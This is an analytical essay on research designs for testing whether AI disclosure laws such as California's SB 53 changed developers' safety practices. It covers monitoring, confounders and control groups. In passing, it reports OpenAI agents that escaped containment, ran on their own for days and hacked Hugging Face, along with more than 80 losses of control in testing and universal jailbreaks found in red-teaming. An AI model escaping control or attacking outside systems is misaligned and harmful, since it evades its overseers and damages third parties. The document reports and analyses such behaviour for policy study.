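# Research designs for detecting whether AI disclosure laws changed developers' safety methods

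## What the disclosure laws require, of whom and from when

An AI disclosure law requires AI developers to publish or report their safety practices without prescribing those practices. California enacted the first American state law of this kind for the most advanced models, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has enacted a third, similar law. All three concern catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological,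 radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

A disclosure law can change a developer's documents without changing its safety methods, meaning the tests, safeguards, reviews and other things it does to find or reduce risk. Suppose a company's report on a new model includes, for the first time, a passage on tests of whether the model can help with biological weapons. A reader can't tell from the passage whether the company started testing because of the law, had already run the same tests for two years without writing them up, or had planned to start that year anyway.

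The difference matters to any legislature thinking of copying California. Disclosure is an inexpensive form of regulation if it alone leads developers to test more and improve their safeguards, but if it changes only their paperwork, a legislature that wants different conduct will have to require it. SB 53 is also meant to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, presents this evidence as a way to ease a dilemma for policymakers, who risk entrenching rules that do not work if they act early and risk serious harm if they wait. On that account, the law could succeed even if no developer changed its tests. *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026), the American Enterprise Institute's overview of the three state laws, defends mandatory transparency partly because the technology outpaces prescriptive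 rules and partly because transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. Supporting the second reason requires evidence about developers' conduct.

### SB 53's two tiers

The lower tier consists of "frontier developers". The statute's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines these as developers that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, the basic arithmetic steps in training. Fine-tuning and other later modifications count towards the total. Before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model of this size, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report giving the developer's web address, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. These are the only required contents,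 so a developer in this tier does not have to report anything about safety testing.

The upper tier is "large frontier developers", which also had more than $500 million in gross revenue, together with their affiliates, in the previous calendar year. Some companies' positions relative to the two cutoffs are disputed. A developer in this tier must write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework" (called a safety framework here), a standing document on how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. It must also add to each model's transparency report a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under the framework. Developers may put all this in a system card, the longer report on testing and safeguards that many of them already published with a new model.

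The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the use of third parties, internal governance, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer must describe its approach to each topic but may choose that approach itself. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) classes the duty on third parties as a self-described policy commitment rather than an audit mandate. As the duty is worded, a company that made little use of outside evaluators could apparently comply by describing that limited use.

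A large frontier developer must follow its own framework and faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't. The same maximum applies if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. The duty to follow the framework could lead a company to bring its practice up to its written promises, or to write promises that are easier to keep. The penalty clause names only large frontier developers, so a smaller company that skips the basic report breaks the law without facing this penalty.

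SB 53 creates a useful record of how frameworks change. A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act does not define "material", so the company initially decides which edits need explaining. A researcher who collected only the published justifications would miss any changes the company judged immaterial.

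Other duties produce information that is mostly not public. Large frontier developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. The exemption matters because developers must publish a transparency report only when they deploy a model, which means making it available to third parties for something other than developing or evaluating it. They don't have to publish one for a model that only their own staff use.

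Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. They must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. So a missing test result can mean that no test took place or that the developer withheld the result, and the description of the redaction may be the only way to tell.

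Both tiers must report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. It covers theft of model weights or loss of control of a model, if either results in death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It also covers a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. In 2026 OpenAI agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state's position was that the episode fell below the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the news site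 Mission Local. If that episode did not qualify, the incident reports are unlikely to serve as a running measure of safety.

The remaining channel for disclosure is employees. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against staff responsible for handling critical safety risks who report a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the act. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting process. For any company that had no such process, adding one changes internal procedure, even if no test or safeguard changes.

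### The other laws and the calendar

SB 53 is one of several laws that reach the same companies within about two and a half years.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Dates | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; fuller duties if revenue also exceeded $500 million the previous year | Report with each model; incident reports in 15 days. Fuller tier: safety framework, risk summaries, confidential internal-use summaries | Signed 29 September 2025; in force 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
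| RAISE Act (New York) | Same two tiers | Largely as SB 53, but incident reports in 72 hours. Fuller tier: registration every two years | Amended 27 March 2026; in force 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Illinois) | Same two tiers | Largely as the RAISE Act. Fuller tier: yearly registration and yearly outside audit | Signed July 2026; in force 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
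| EU AI Act, general-purpose duties | Providers of general-purpose models; extra duties for "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Technical documentation and a public summary of training content. Extra: evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026; older models have until 2 August 2027 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
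| EU Code | Developers that choose to sign | Safety chapter: safety framework and model reports, sent to the EU's AI Office | Published 10 July 2025 | None of its own |
| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | Safety duties from 10^26 operations | Identify, assess and reduce risks; send results to the science ministry | In force 22 January 2026 | 30 million won, after a grace period of at least a year |

New York's law closely resembles California's because amendments in March 2026 removed an audit duty and a ban on unreasonably risky releases, and replaced the original size thresholds with California's. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists the differences that remain. New York's incident deadline is shorter, large developers must file an ownership disclosure statement and pay a fee, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules, possibly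 including further reporting duties. New York also dropped the special protection for whistleblowers that California kept. When New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers covered by SB 53 will already have had near-identical framework and reporting duties for a year, so a visible jump in anything except incident handling would be surprising.

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the step beyond the other two states. (It dates the governor's signature to 6 July; Latham & Watkins give 7 July.) The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives the auditor access to unredacted documents and requires a report on whether the developer substantially complied, where it deviated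 and how good its internal controls are. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days. The auditor can compare what a company wrote with what it did, which no outside reader of a framework can do, but an audit cannot show whether the company would have done the same without the law.

The framework and audit requirements in the Illinois bill start in 2028. The bill states no delay for the reports on individual models, so those seem to be due from 1 January 2027, though the date is a little unclear. The bill also requires large developers to supply their risk summaries in machine-readable form, which would save anyone comparing system cards a good deal of work.

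The European and Korean laws fit the label "disclosure law" less well because they require risk management itself. The EU AI Act obliges providers of the largest models to evaluate them and mitigate systemic risks, whether or not anyone outside the regulator reads about it. A developer can show compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code in the table). South Korea requires developers to manage risks and send the results to a ministry. The thresholds also differ. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but below the thresholds in California, New York, Illinois and South Korea, so a company can be covered for one duty and not for another.

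Congress could still override the state laws, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. A June House draft from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed pre-empting state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a Senate draft that would override state AI laws, place a duty of care on developers and let the government block unsafe models. Neither draft appears to have become law by early December 2026. The Justice Department also joined a suit by the developer xAI against a Colorado AI law (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026), but no similar suit against SB 53 seems to have followed. The uncertainty may affect behaviour, because a company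 that expects pre-emption has a reason to update its documents and put off anything expensive.

California has meanwhile added to its own rules. AB 1405 and SB 813, which set up a state-recognised system of AI audits and independent verification bodies, were among the bills the governor had not vetoed by the deadline of 30 September 2026, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). If a developer brings in more outside evaluators in 2027, these laws will be a possible explanation alongside SB 53.

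### What it takes to say that a law had an effect

An example from outside AI is a town that requires every café with more than 20 seats to hang its kitchen-cleaning schedule in the window from 1 March. An inspector scores all the town's kitchens for cleanliness, and the larger cafés average 70 points in February and 80 in April. Did the rule cause the increase?

The answer depends on how clean those same kitchens would have been in April if the town had never made the rule. This is the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it because the town did make the rule. The February score is a poor substitute because other things happened between February and April. Suppose a stomach bug went round in late February and frightened every café owner into cleaning more thoroughly. The bug is a confounder, meaning something other than the rule that coincides with it and also affects the result, so its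 influence is easily mistaken for the rule's.

The smaller cafés can act as a control group, which is a set of cases outside the rule whose change is used to estimate what would have happened anyway. They didn't have to hang a schedule, but the bug frightened their owners too. If their average rose from 68 to 75, then 7 of the larger cafés' 10 points probably had nothing to do with the rule, and its estimated effect is 3 points. This works only if larger and smaller cafés would have improved by the same amount without the rule.

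A placebo test checks that assumption. The inspector repeats the calculation for a period when there was no rule, say the previous September to November, and should get roughly zero. If the larger cafés also gained 3 points on the smaller ones that autumn, they were already improving faster, and the spring figure is not evidence that the rule worked. The inspector could also look at something the rule could not plausibly affect, such as the price of a coffee. These tests apply to scores for the kitchens themselves. Scoring the schedules in the windows would show a huge effect without measuring whether the kitchens were any cleaner.

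Every part of the exercise is harder with SB 53. Major developers would have disclosed something even without the law. The legislature itself found that they had already made it an industry practice to create, use and publish safety frameworks, and complained only that reporting was inconsistent and, from some developers, insufficient. Other government actions also confound the comparison. South Korea's law took effect three weeks after SB 53, and the European Commission gained its power to fine seven months after SB 53. In June 2026, as Latham & Watkins note, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. Changes in the models are another confounder. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers point to models that have found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and a company whose own model can do that has reason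 to tighten its safeguards whatever the law requires.

A control group is hard to find because only about a dozen developers are worth studying, and those outside the cutoffs tend to be smaller, poorer or further from the frontier. Developers also had advance warning of the rule. The bill dates from 7 January 2025, almost a year before it took effect, and they helped shape it.

### The state of knowledge

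The International AI Safety Report 2026, a survey of the science by a large international panel under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, judged it too early to assess the effects of such laws in detail. It could hardly have concluded otherwise, since it came out in February 2026, when SB 53 had been in effect for about a month. No later study appears to have claimed a measured effect on safety methods. The Carnegie report of November 2026 is a guide to implementing the law, and it presents California's experience as a source of evidence for future federal policy. Like almost everyone who knows this field well, its writing group is close to the subject. One member now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic.

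Lawyers' advice to developers comes closest to a claim that the companies have changed internally. Latham & Watkins address some of their recommendations to developers that have "already implemented governance structures in response to" the California or New York laws. This suggests that some developers have done so, since the firm's lawyers may well know of examples. But they name no company and describe no structure, and the phrase may just be a tactful way of addressing clients.

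From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must produce one on whistleblower reports. Both will be anonymised and aggregated, so neither will name the developers concerned. The incident report could be very short, given the events that fell below the threshold in 2026. By 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must also recommend whether to update the definitions that determine which developers the law covers.

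## What would count as a change in safety methods

Researchers studying SB 53's effect need to decide what they will measure at each developer before they choose a comparison. Otherwise they will probably measure whatever is easiest to collect, which for AI developers is published text.

Studies need to distinguish what a developer promises, what it reports having done and what it does. Its safety framework contains the promises, and its system cards contain the reports. Its practices are the tests it runs, the staff it assigns, the safeguards it switches on and its decisions about when to release a model. A disclosure law acts directly only on the promises and reports. It can change practices only indirectly, for instance because a company fears the penalty for breaking its own framework, or because staff who have to describe a test in public notice that it is a poor one.

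Suppose a developer gives an independent laboratory two weeks to test each new model before release. In January the developer adds a promise of outside testing to its framework, and in April its system card names the laboratory for the first time. Neither addition changes the laboratory's work. In July the developer cuts the laboratory's access to three days, and both documents remain accurate because neither said how long the access would last. A researcher reading only the documents would record two improvements and miss the only change in method, which was for the worse.

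On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, and kept its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The new document commits the company to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, one of which is loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers. On this basis the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times. OpenAI said it was confident of its compliance. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. The system cards don't match the commitment, but this doesn't show whether OpenAI's staff assessed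 loss of control without publishing the result.

### Candidate outcomes

The table lists practices that a disclosure law might plausibly change and the records a researcher could use to follow them.

| Outcome | Who produces the data | Does the developer control it? | How often observed | Does the law create the record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators' access and time | Developer and evaluator | Largely: it grants access and influences what evaluators publish | Each major release | Partly: SB 53 requires the extent of outside involvement, but not hours |
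| Tests on internally used models | Developer | Yes | Summaries to the state, by default every three months | Yes, but the summaries are confidential |
| Release delays and pauses | Developer, sometimes the press | Yes: planned dates are private | Irregularly | No |
| Security audits | Hired auditor | Mostly: it sets the scope and holds the report | Varies by company | Not under SB 53; Illinois requires compliance audits from 2028 |
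| Hiring of safety staff | Developer; job advertisements and staff profiles | Partly | Continuously | No |
| Incident reports | Developer, victims or members of the public | Partly: much depends on what it detects and how it classifies it | When an incident occurs; state totals yearly from 2027 | Yes |

The records that show most directly what developers do are mostly confidential, and the records that developers don't control lack detail. A job advertisement, for example, has a reliable date but gives little idea of what the new employee will do.

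Outside testing is the best documented of these outcomes, but it is hard to choose a unit for measuring it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which covers a coding model released in February 2026, names two private evaluators, Irregular and Apollo Research, and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. The UK institute spent about 10 hours on manual red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat a safeguard) and found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round the safeguards on many different requests. Two other campaigns took 3,526 hours, but they tested an automated monitor combined with earlier models, not GPT-5.3-Codex itself. OpenAI also noted that more skilled groups found jailbreaks faster. Counting hours would therefore rank the UK institute's work far below campaigns that may have been no more thorough.

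It would be better to record which version of the model the testers had, what access they got, how long before release they got it, and whether their findings could have changed the decision to release. The longer campaigns found six complete universal jailbreaks, which OpenAI judged no obstacle to launch because other safeguards were in place and it would fix the gaps later. That judgment may have been sound, but a count of tests would not capture it, and a law might change such release decisions.

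Outsiders usually can't see how developers test the models they use internally. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a rare account. Limited internal use of a long-running model exposed kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed, so it paused access and used the failures to build new tests. In August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success, while it strengthened its safeguards. Both are real changes in practice, but OpenAI made them after its own models misbehaved. Because both fall in SB 53's first year, a simple comparison of 2025 with 2026 would attribute them to the law.

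None of these outcomes has an agreed direction of improvement. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on how to manage frontier AI risks, and warns that some emerging practices may undermine established risk management. A developer that doubles its number of tests may have added useful tests or split existing ones in two. Researchers should first establish that a method changed, and only then assess whether the change made anyone safer.

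### How compulsory reporting imitates a change in practice

When a law requires developers to report a safety practice, the practice can look new even if they already followed it. Suppose ten developers release models in both 2025 and 2026. In 2025, six use outside testers, but only three mention it in their system cards. A law then makes all ten report whether they use outside testers. In 2026, seven use them, and all seven report it in their system cards. The number of developers reporting outside testing rises from three to seven, but the number using it rises only from six to seven.

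The visible share is the share of developers that follow the practice, multiplied by the share of those that report it. It is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 before the law and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 after it. The one new user of outside testers accounts for 0.1 of the 0.4 increase, and the other 0.3 comes from the three developers that had been using them without reporting it. The visible share can even rise when fewer developers follow the practice. If one of the original six had stopped outside testing in 2026 and no others had started, the cards would still show a rise from three to five.

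A control group doesn't remove this error. Uncovered developers would still report about half of what they do, so covered developers would report more safety practices than uncovered ones. The law would have caused that difference, but it would be a mistake to call it a change in safety methods.

In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, published on 5 February 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had begun monitoring its internally deployed models five months earlier, or around September 2025. Dating the practice by the card's publication would place its start a month after SB 53 took effect instead of about four months before. The earlier date does not rule out the law's influence, since the bill had been public since January 2025. OpenAI says the monitoring grew out of work it had done on detecting deception before releasing GPT-5.

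The best remedy is a record that would exist without the law. Outside evaluators have contracts, invoices and access logs, and some publish their own findings. Archived web pages carry dates. Voluntary disclosures from before the law also help. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists six releases, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, for which the company had already published findings under its framework. A study of OpenAI could start from those findings, though the company chose what went into them.

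A researcher can reconstruct past safety practices where no independent record survives. For every model released since, say, January 2024, the researcher asks the developer and each evaluator separately who had access, to which version, for how long and with what result, and accepts an answer only if a document from the time supports it. Because the questions are the same for models released before and after the law took effect, new reporting rules have much less influence on the answers. The method favours companies that kept good records, and a developer that wants to appear to have acted voluntarily can choose which files to hand over. Staff testimony can fill some of the gaps.

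### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Compliance looks like a convenient outcome to measure, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, which are public. GPT-5.3-Codex was an early test of whether outsiders can judge compliance by reading the frameworks.

OpenAI treated the model as its first with "High" capability in cybersecurity, which in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) means, roughly, that a model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached this level but could not rule it out. The framework's requirements for a High rating in cybersecurity include safeguards against misalignment (a model working against its developers' intentions) when staff use the model on a large scale inside the company. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported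 the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had therefore broken a promise that SB 53 now made binding.

OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred together with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had shown that ability.

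The Midas Project can cite the framework's item requiring the safeguards, which contains no condition about autonomy. OpenAI can cite the neighbouring column, which describes the risk that the safeguards are meant to address and refers to cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. A separate table requires a report on misalignment safeguards for models with High capability in any tracked area, but this requirement appears in the row on long-range autonomy, so it may apply only to models with that autonomy.

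The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* also cites the introduction to the system card, where OpenAI wrote of "activating the associated safeguards". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, saw no ambiguity. The Midas Project has the better case on the literal wording of the requirement, but there was doubt about its meaning before the dispute. Zach Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written when the text came out in April 2025, summarised the rule as "probably" requiring misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use.

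Agreeing on what the wording meant would not have settled whether OpenAI complied. Under OpenAI's reading, the question was whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this and relied on proxies and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker model already led public benchmarks for autonomous work. Under the Midas Project's reading, the question was whether OpenAI's existing measures were enough. OpenAI was monitoring all internal use of Codex with its standard tools, but only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report. A yes-or-no compliance score cannot represent a partial safeguard like this.

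In February the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on the claim by early December 2026. The same safeguard came into question again in July, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines*, Nolan (2026) reports that the models operated on their own for days and that Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, argued that OpenAI's February defence could not cover them. By then it was also less clear which promises were binding, because OpenAI had published its separate governance framework in May and Nolan described the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment.

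California sued OpenAI in November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company failed to comply with its own internal policies. But the complaint's caption cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance statutes, not SB 53, and its opening allegations concern the July attack and similar incidents.

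A study would do better to measure the disputed practice itself: whether OpenAI monitored internal use of the model, when the monitoring began, how much of that use it covered, and whether it could stop an action or only record it. These facts are the same under either reading of the framework. If the study also needs a compliance score, it can calculate the score under each reading and check whether the conclusion changes. OpenAI has said that later versions of the framework will state its intended meaning explicitly, so a comparison of framework texts could find that the promise was weakened even if the company's practices had not changed.

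### Why incident counts mislead

A fall in reported incidents after a law might not mean that safety improved, because the official count can miss nearly all incidents. For example, it omits the attack on Hugging Face because the state placed the attack below SB 53's reporting threshold, although a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI called the legal answer "far from clear". The commentary also notes that New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, so more state laws will not fill the gap. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents, none of which triggered SB 53 either.

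For the same year, the state's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure came from an investigation rather than from the reporting duty. The state had opened a formal inquiry in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The complaint also accuses OpenAI of refusing to detail all the incidents it knew about, so even this number is a poor baseline for later years.

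Incident counts also depend on how many incidents the developer notices. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to OpenAI's own testing. Suppose a developer has 20 incidents in one year and notices 5 of them. After improving both its containment and its monitoring, it has 12 incidents the next year and notices 9. Its reported count rises from 5 to 9 even though it has become safer.

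A company that runs ten times as many agents will tend to have more incidents even if each agent is just as safe, so incident counts need to be adjusted for usage. SB 53 requires a report to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the statutory text published by Counsel Stack, a legal database. It does not specifically require the developer to state how much it had been running its models, which is needed for the adjustment, or how it found the incident. Members of the public may also file reports, which could catch incidents that developers miss but would make the count rise with press attention.

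If the definition of a reportable incident changed, counts from before and after the change would not be comparable. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. If the legislature widened the reporting duty, the count could jump as soon as the amendment took effect, even if models misbehaved no more often than before. Researchers could learn more by measuring the time between an incident and its discovery, and the share of known incidents that the developer found itself, using the same definition of an incident throughout.

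### Outside audits as a source of data

Independent auditors could observe practice directly. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving them secure access to non-public material, including governance records, training processes, the allocation of computing power and interviews with staff. They argue that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test or whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. Several contributors work for organisations that already evaluate AI models, such as Apollo Research and METR, and may gain if demand for audits grows. Their point about access still holds, because the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex depended largely on facts that only OpenAI could check.

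Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits by four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. They recommend the next level, which gives auditors more access and a view of the whole company, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. A researcher comparing audits over time would have to hold the level constant, because auditors with better access will find more faults even if the company has not changed.

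Estimating a law's effect also requires a measurement from before the law. Illinois's compulsory audits will start two years after SB 53 took effect, so they will provide no baseline unless the auditors examine earlier practices. They could do this with fairly little effort by using dated internal documents to record when each practice began. The audits are limited, too, because a company with an undemanding framework can pass. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors also judge companies against regulations and the industry's best practices, which would make results easier to compare across developers. They warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change, so a study would need dated findings rather than one grade per year.

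## Comparing covered and uncovered developers over time

A researcher with dated records of several developers' practices can repeat the café comparison for AI companies by subtracting the change among uncovered developers from the change among covered ones. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

### The calculation and what it assumes

In a hypothetical study, a researcher checks nine developers for 25 safety practices, such as giving outside testers access before release. SB 53 requires six of the nine to publish and follow a safety framework. The researcher scores all nine for 2025 and 2026, using internal records rather than published text.

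| Group | Average practices in 2025 | Average practices in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six covered developers | 14 | 19 | +5 |
| Three uncovered developers | 6 | 9 | +3 |

The estimate is the covered group's change minus the uncovered group's change:

(19 − 14) − (9 − 6) = 2

On this reading, covered developers would have reached 17 practices without the law, and the law added two more. The two-practice estimate applies only to covered developers. The law might have had a larger or smaller effect on the other three if it had covered them.

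The calculation assumes that, without the law, the average outcome would have changed by the same amount in both groups, even if they started at different levels. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) formally sets out this assumption, called parallel trends. Nobody can check it directly, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the law. The method also assumes that developers did not respond before the law took effect, which is doubtful for a bill that was public for a year.

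The estimate depends on whether we assume that, without the law, both groups would have added the same number of practices or grown at the same rate. The uncovered developers' average rose by three practices, an increase of 50%. If the covered developers' average would also have risen by 50% without the law, it would have reached 21 (14 × 1.5), and the estimate becomes minus 2. The same four averages can therefore imply that the law added two practices or removed two. Neither assumption is obviously right, because a developer with 6 practices still has the easy ones to add, while a developer with 14 has only 11 left on the list.

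The two scales would give the same result if both groups started at the same level, but developers start far apart. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores measure written commitments, but the companies' practices may well differ as much.

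Researchers usually check for differences in trend by running a placebo test on an earlier period, such as 2024 to 2025. Roth and colleagues warn that these tests often miss real differences, and that relying only on studies that pass them introduces another bias. One alternative they describe is to assume that, without the law, the trends would have diverged no more than they did before it. If covered developers gained one more practice than uncovered ones in the year before SB 53, the estimate of 2 becomes a range from 1 to 3. If they gained two more, the range is 0 to 4, and the study can't rule out that the law had no effect. There is little earlier data on AI developers to use for this, since most of the 12 companies published their first frameworks only after a 2024 summit in Seoul.

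### Who could serve as the control group

Smaller frontier developers in America and Europe are one possible comparison group. They hire from the same pool of researchers as the large companies, and their staff read the same papers. But their models tend to be less capable, and developers have more reason to add safeguards to more capable models. Covered developers might therefore have added practices faster even without SB 53, in which case the comparison would overstate the law's effect. Some smaller developers are also partly covered, because California requires the basic transparency report from them.

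Chinese developers are further from California's reach, and some build very capable models. SB 53 defines developers by computing power and revenue, not nationality, so a large Chinese company could be legally covered, although California might struggle to enforce its duties. The company would also be subject to Chinese rules, which change on a different schedule. Data would be hard to get, since Brundage and colleagues note that China's Cybersecurity Law requires companies to store "important data" locally and get government approval before sending it abroad.

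Chinese developers also do not work in isolation from Western safety practice. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and MiniMax, alongside Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, which scored the 12 frameworks. One of the report's co-leads is at the University of Cambridge. The report recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment and setting capability thresholds in advance, both of which are standard in Western safety frameworks.

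Laboratories that publish their models' weights are awkward controls for a different reason. Once anyone can download a model, its developer can't monitor how people use it or withdraw their access. If 5 of the 25 practices depend on running the model on the developer's own servers, an open-weight laboratory can't score above 20. A fairer list would include only practices available to both kinds of developer, such as tests before release. Publishing the weights also doesn't exempt a company from SB 53, so the uncovered laboratories in this group are mostly small or Chinese and have the same problems as controls that other small or Chinese laboratories do.

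The EU Code seems to divide developers more cleanly, because companies chose whether to sign it. By September 2026, the European Commission's official page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta and the main Chinese developers were not on the list. Bertuzzi (2025) had reported Meta's refusal in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, when the first signatories were announced. Meta looks like a good match for the signatories because it is a large American company with its own frontier models.

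But the EU AI Act still applies to Meta. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that providers that do not sign the code must demonstrate compliance in some other way. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent those requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers, and expected providers either to have signed or to be complying with the code's three chapters by another route. Because the law binds everyone, comparing Meta with the signatories would estimate the effect of signing the code, not of the law. That estimate could be too high or too low. Companies that already followed most of the code had the least to lose by signing it, while Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, which gives a company that has not signed more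 reason to document its safety work.

xAI signed part of the code, but the wrong part for this purpose. It announced in July 2025 that it would sign the chapter on safety and security, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported, and the Commission's list confirms that it signed only that chapter. It has to show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. For a study of safety methods, xAI therefore belongs with the signatories.

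The code also contaminates comparisons under SB 53. A researcher might pick Cohere and Mistral, two smaller companies, as uncovered developers in California, but both signed the code. Its safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, but if either company trains a model above the EU's threshold, it takes on duties much like those in SB 53. Brundage and colleagues explain that signatories must have independent evaluators assess these models, including after release, if they can find qualified ones. An increase in outside testing at Mistral could come from that rule, and subtracting it from the change at covered developers would hide a similar increase caused by SB 53.

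### When the law also changes uncovered developers

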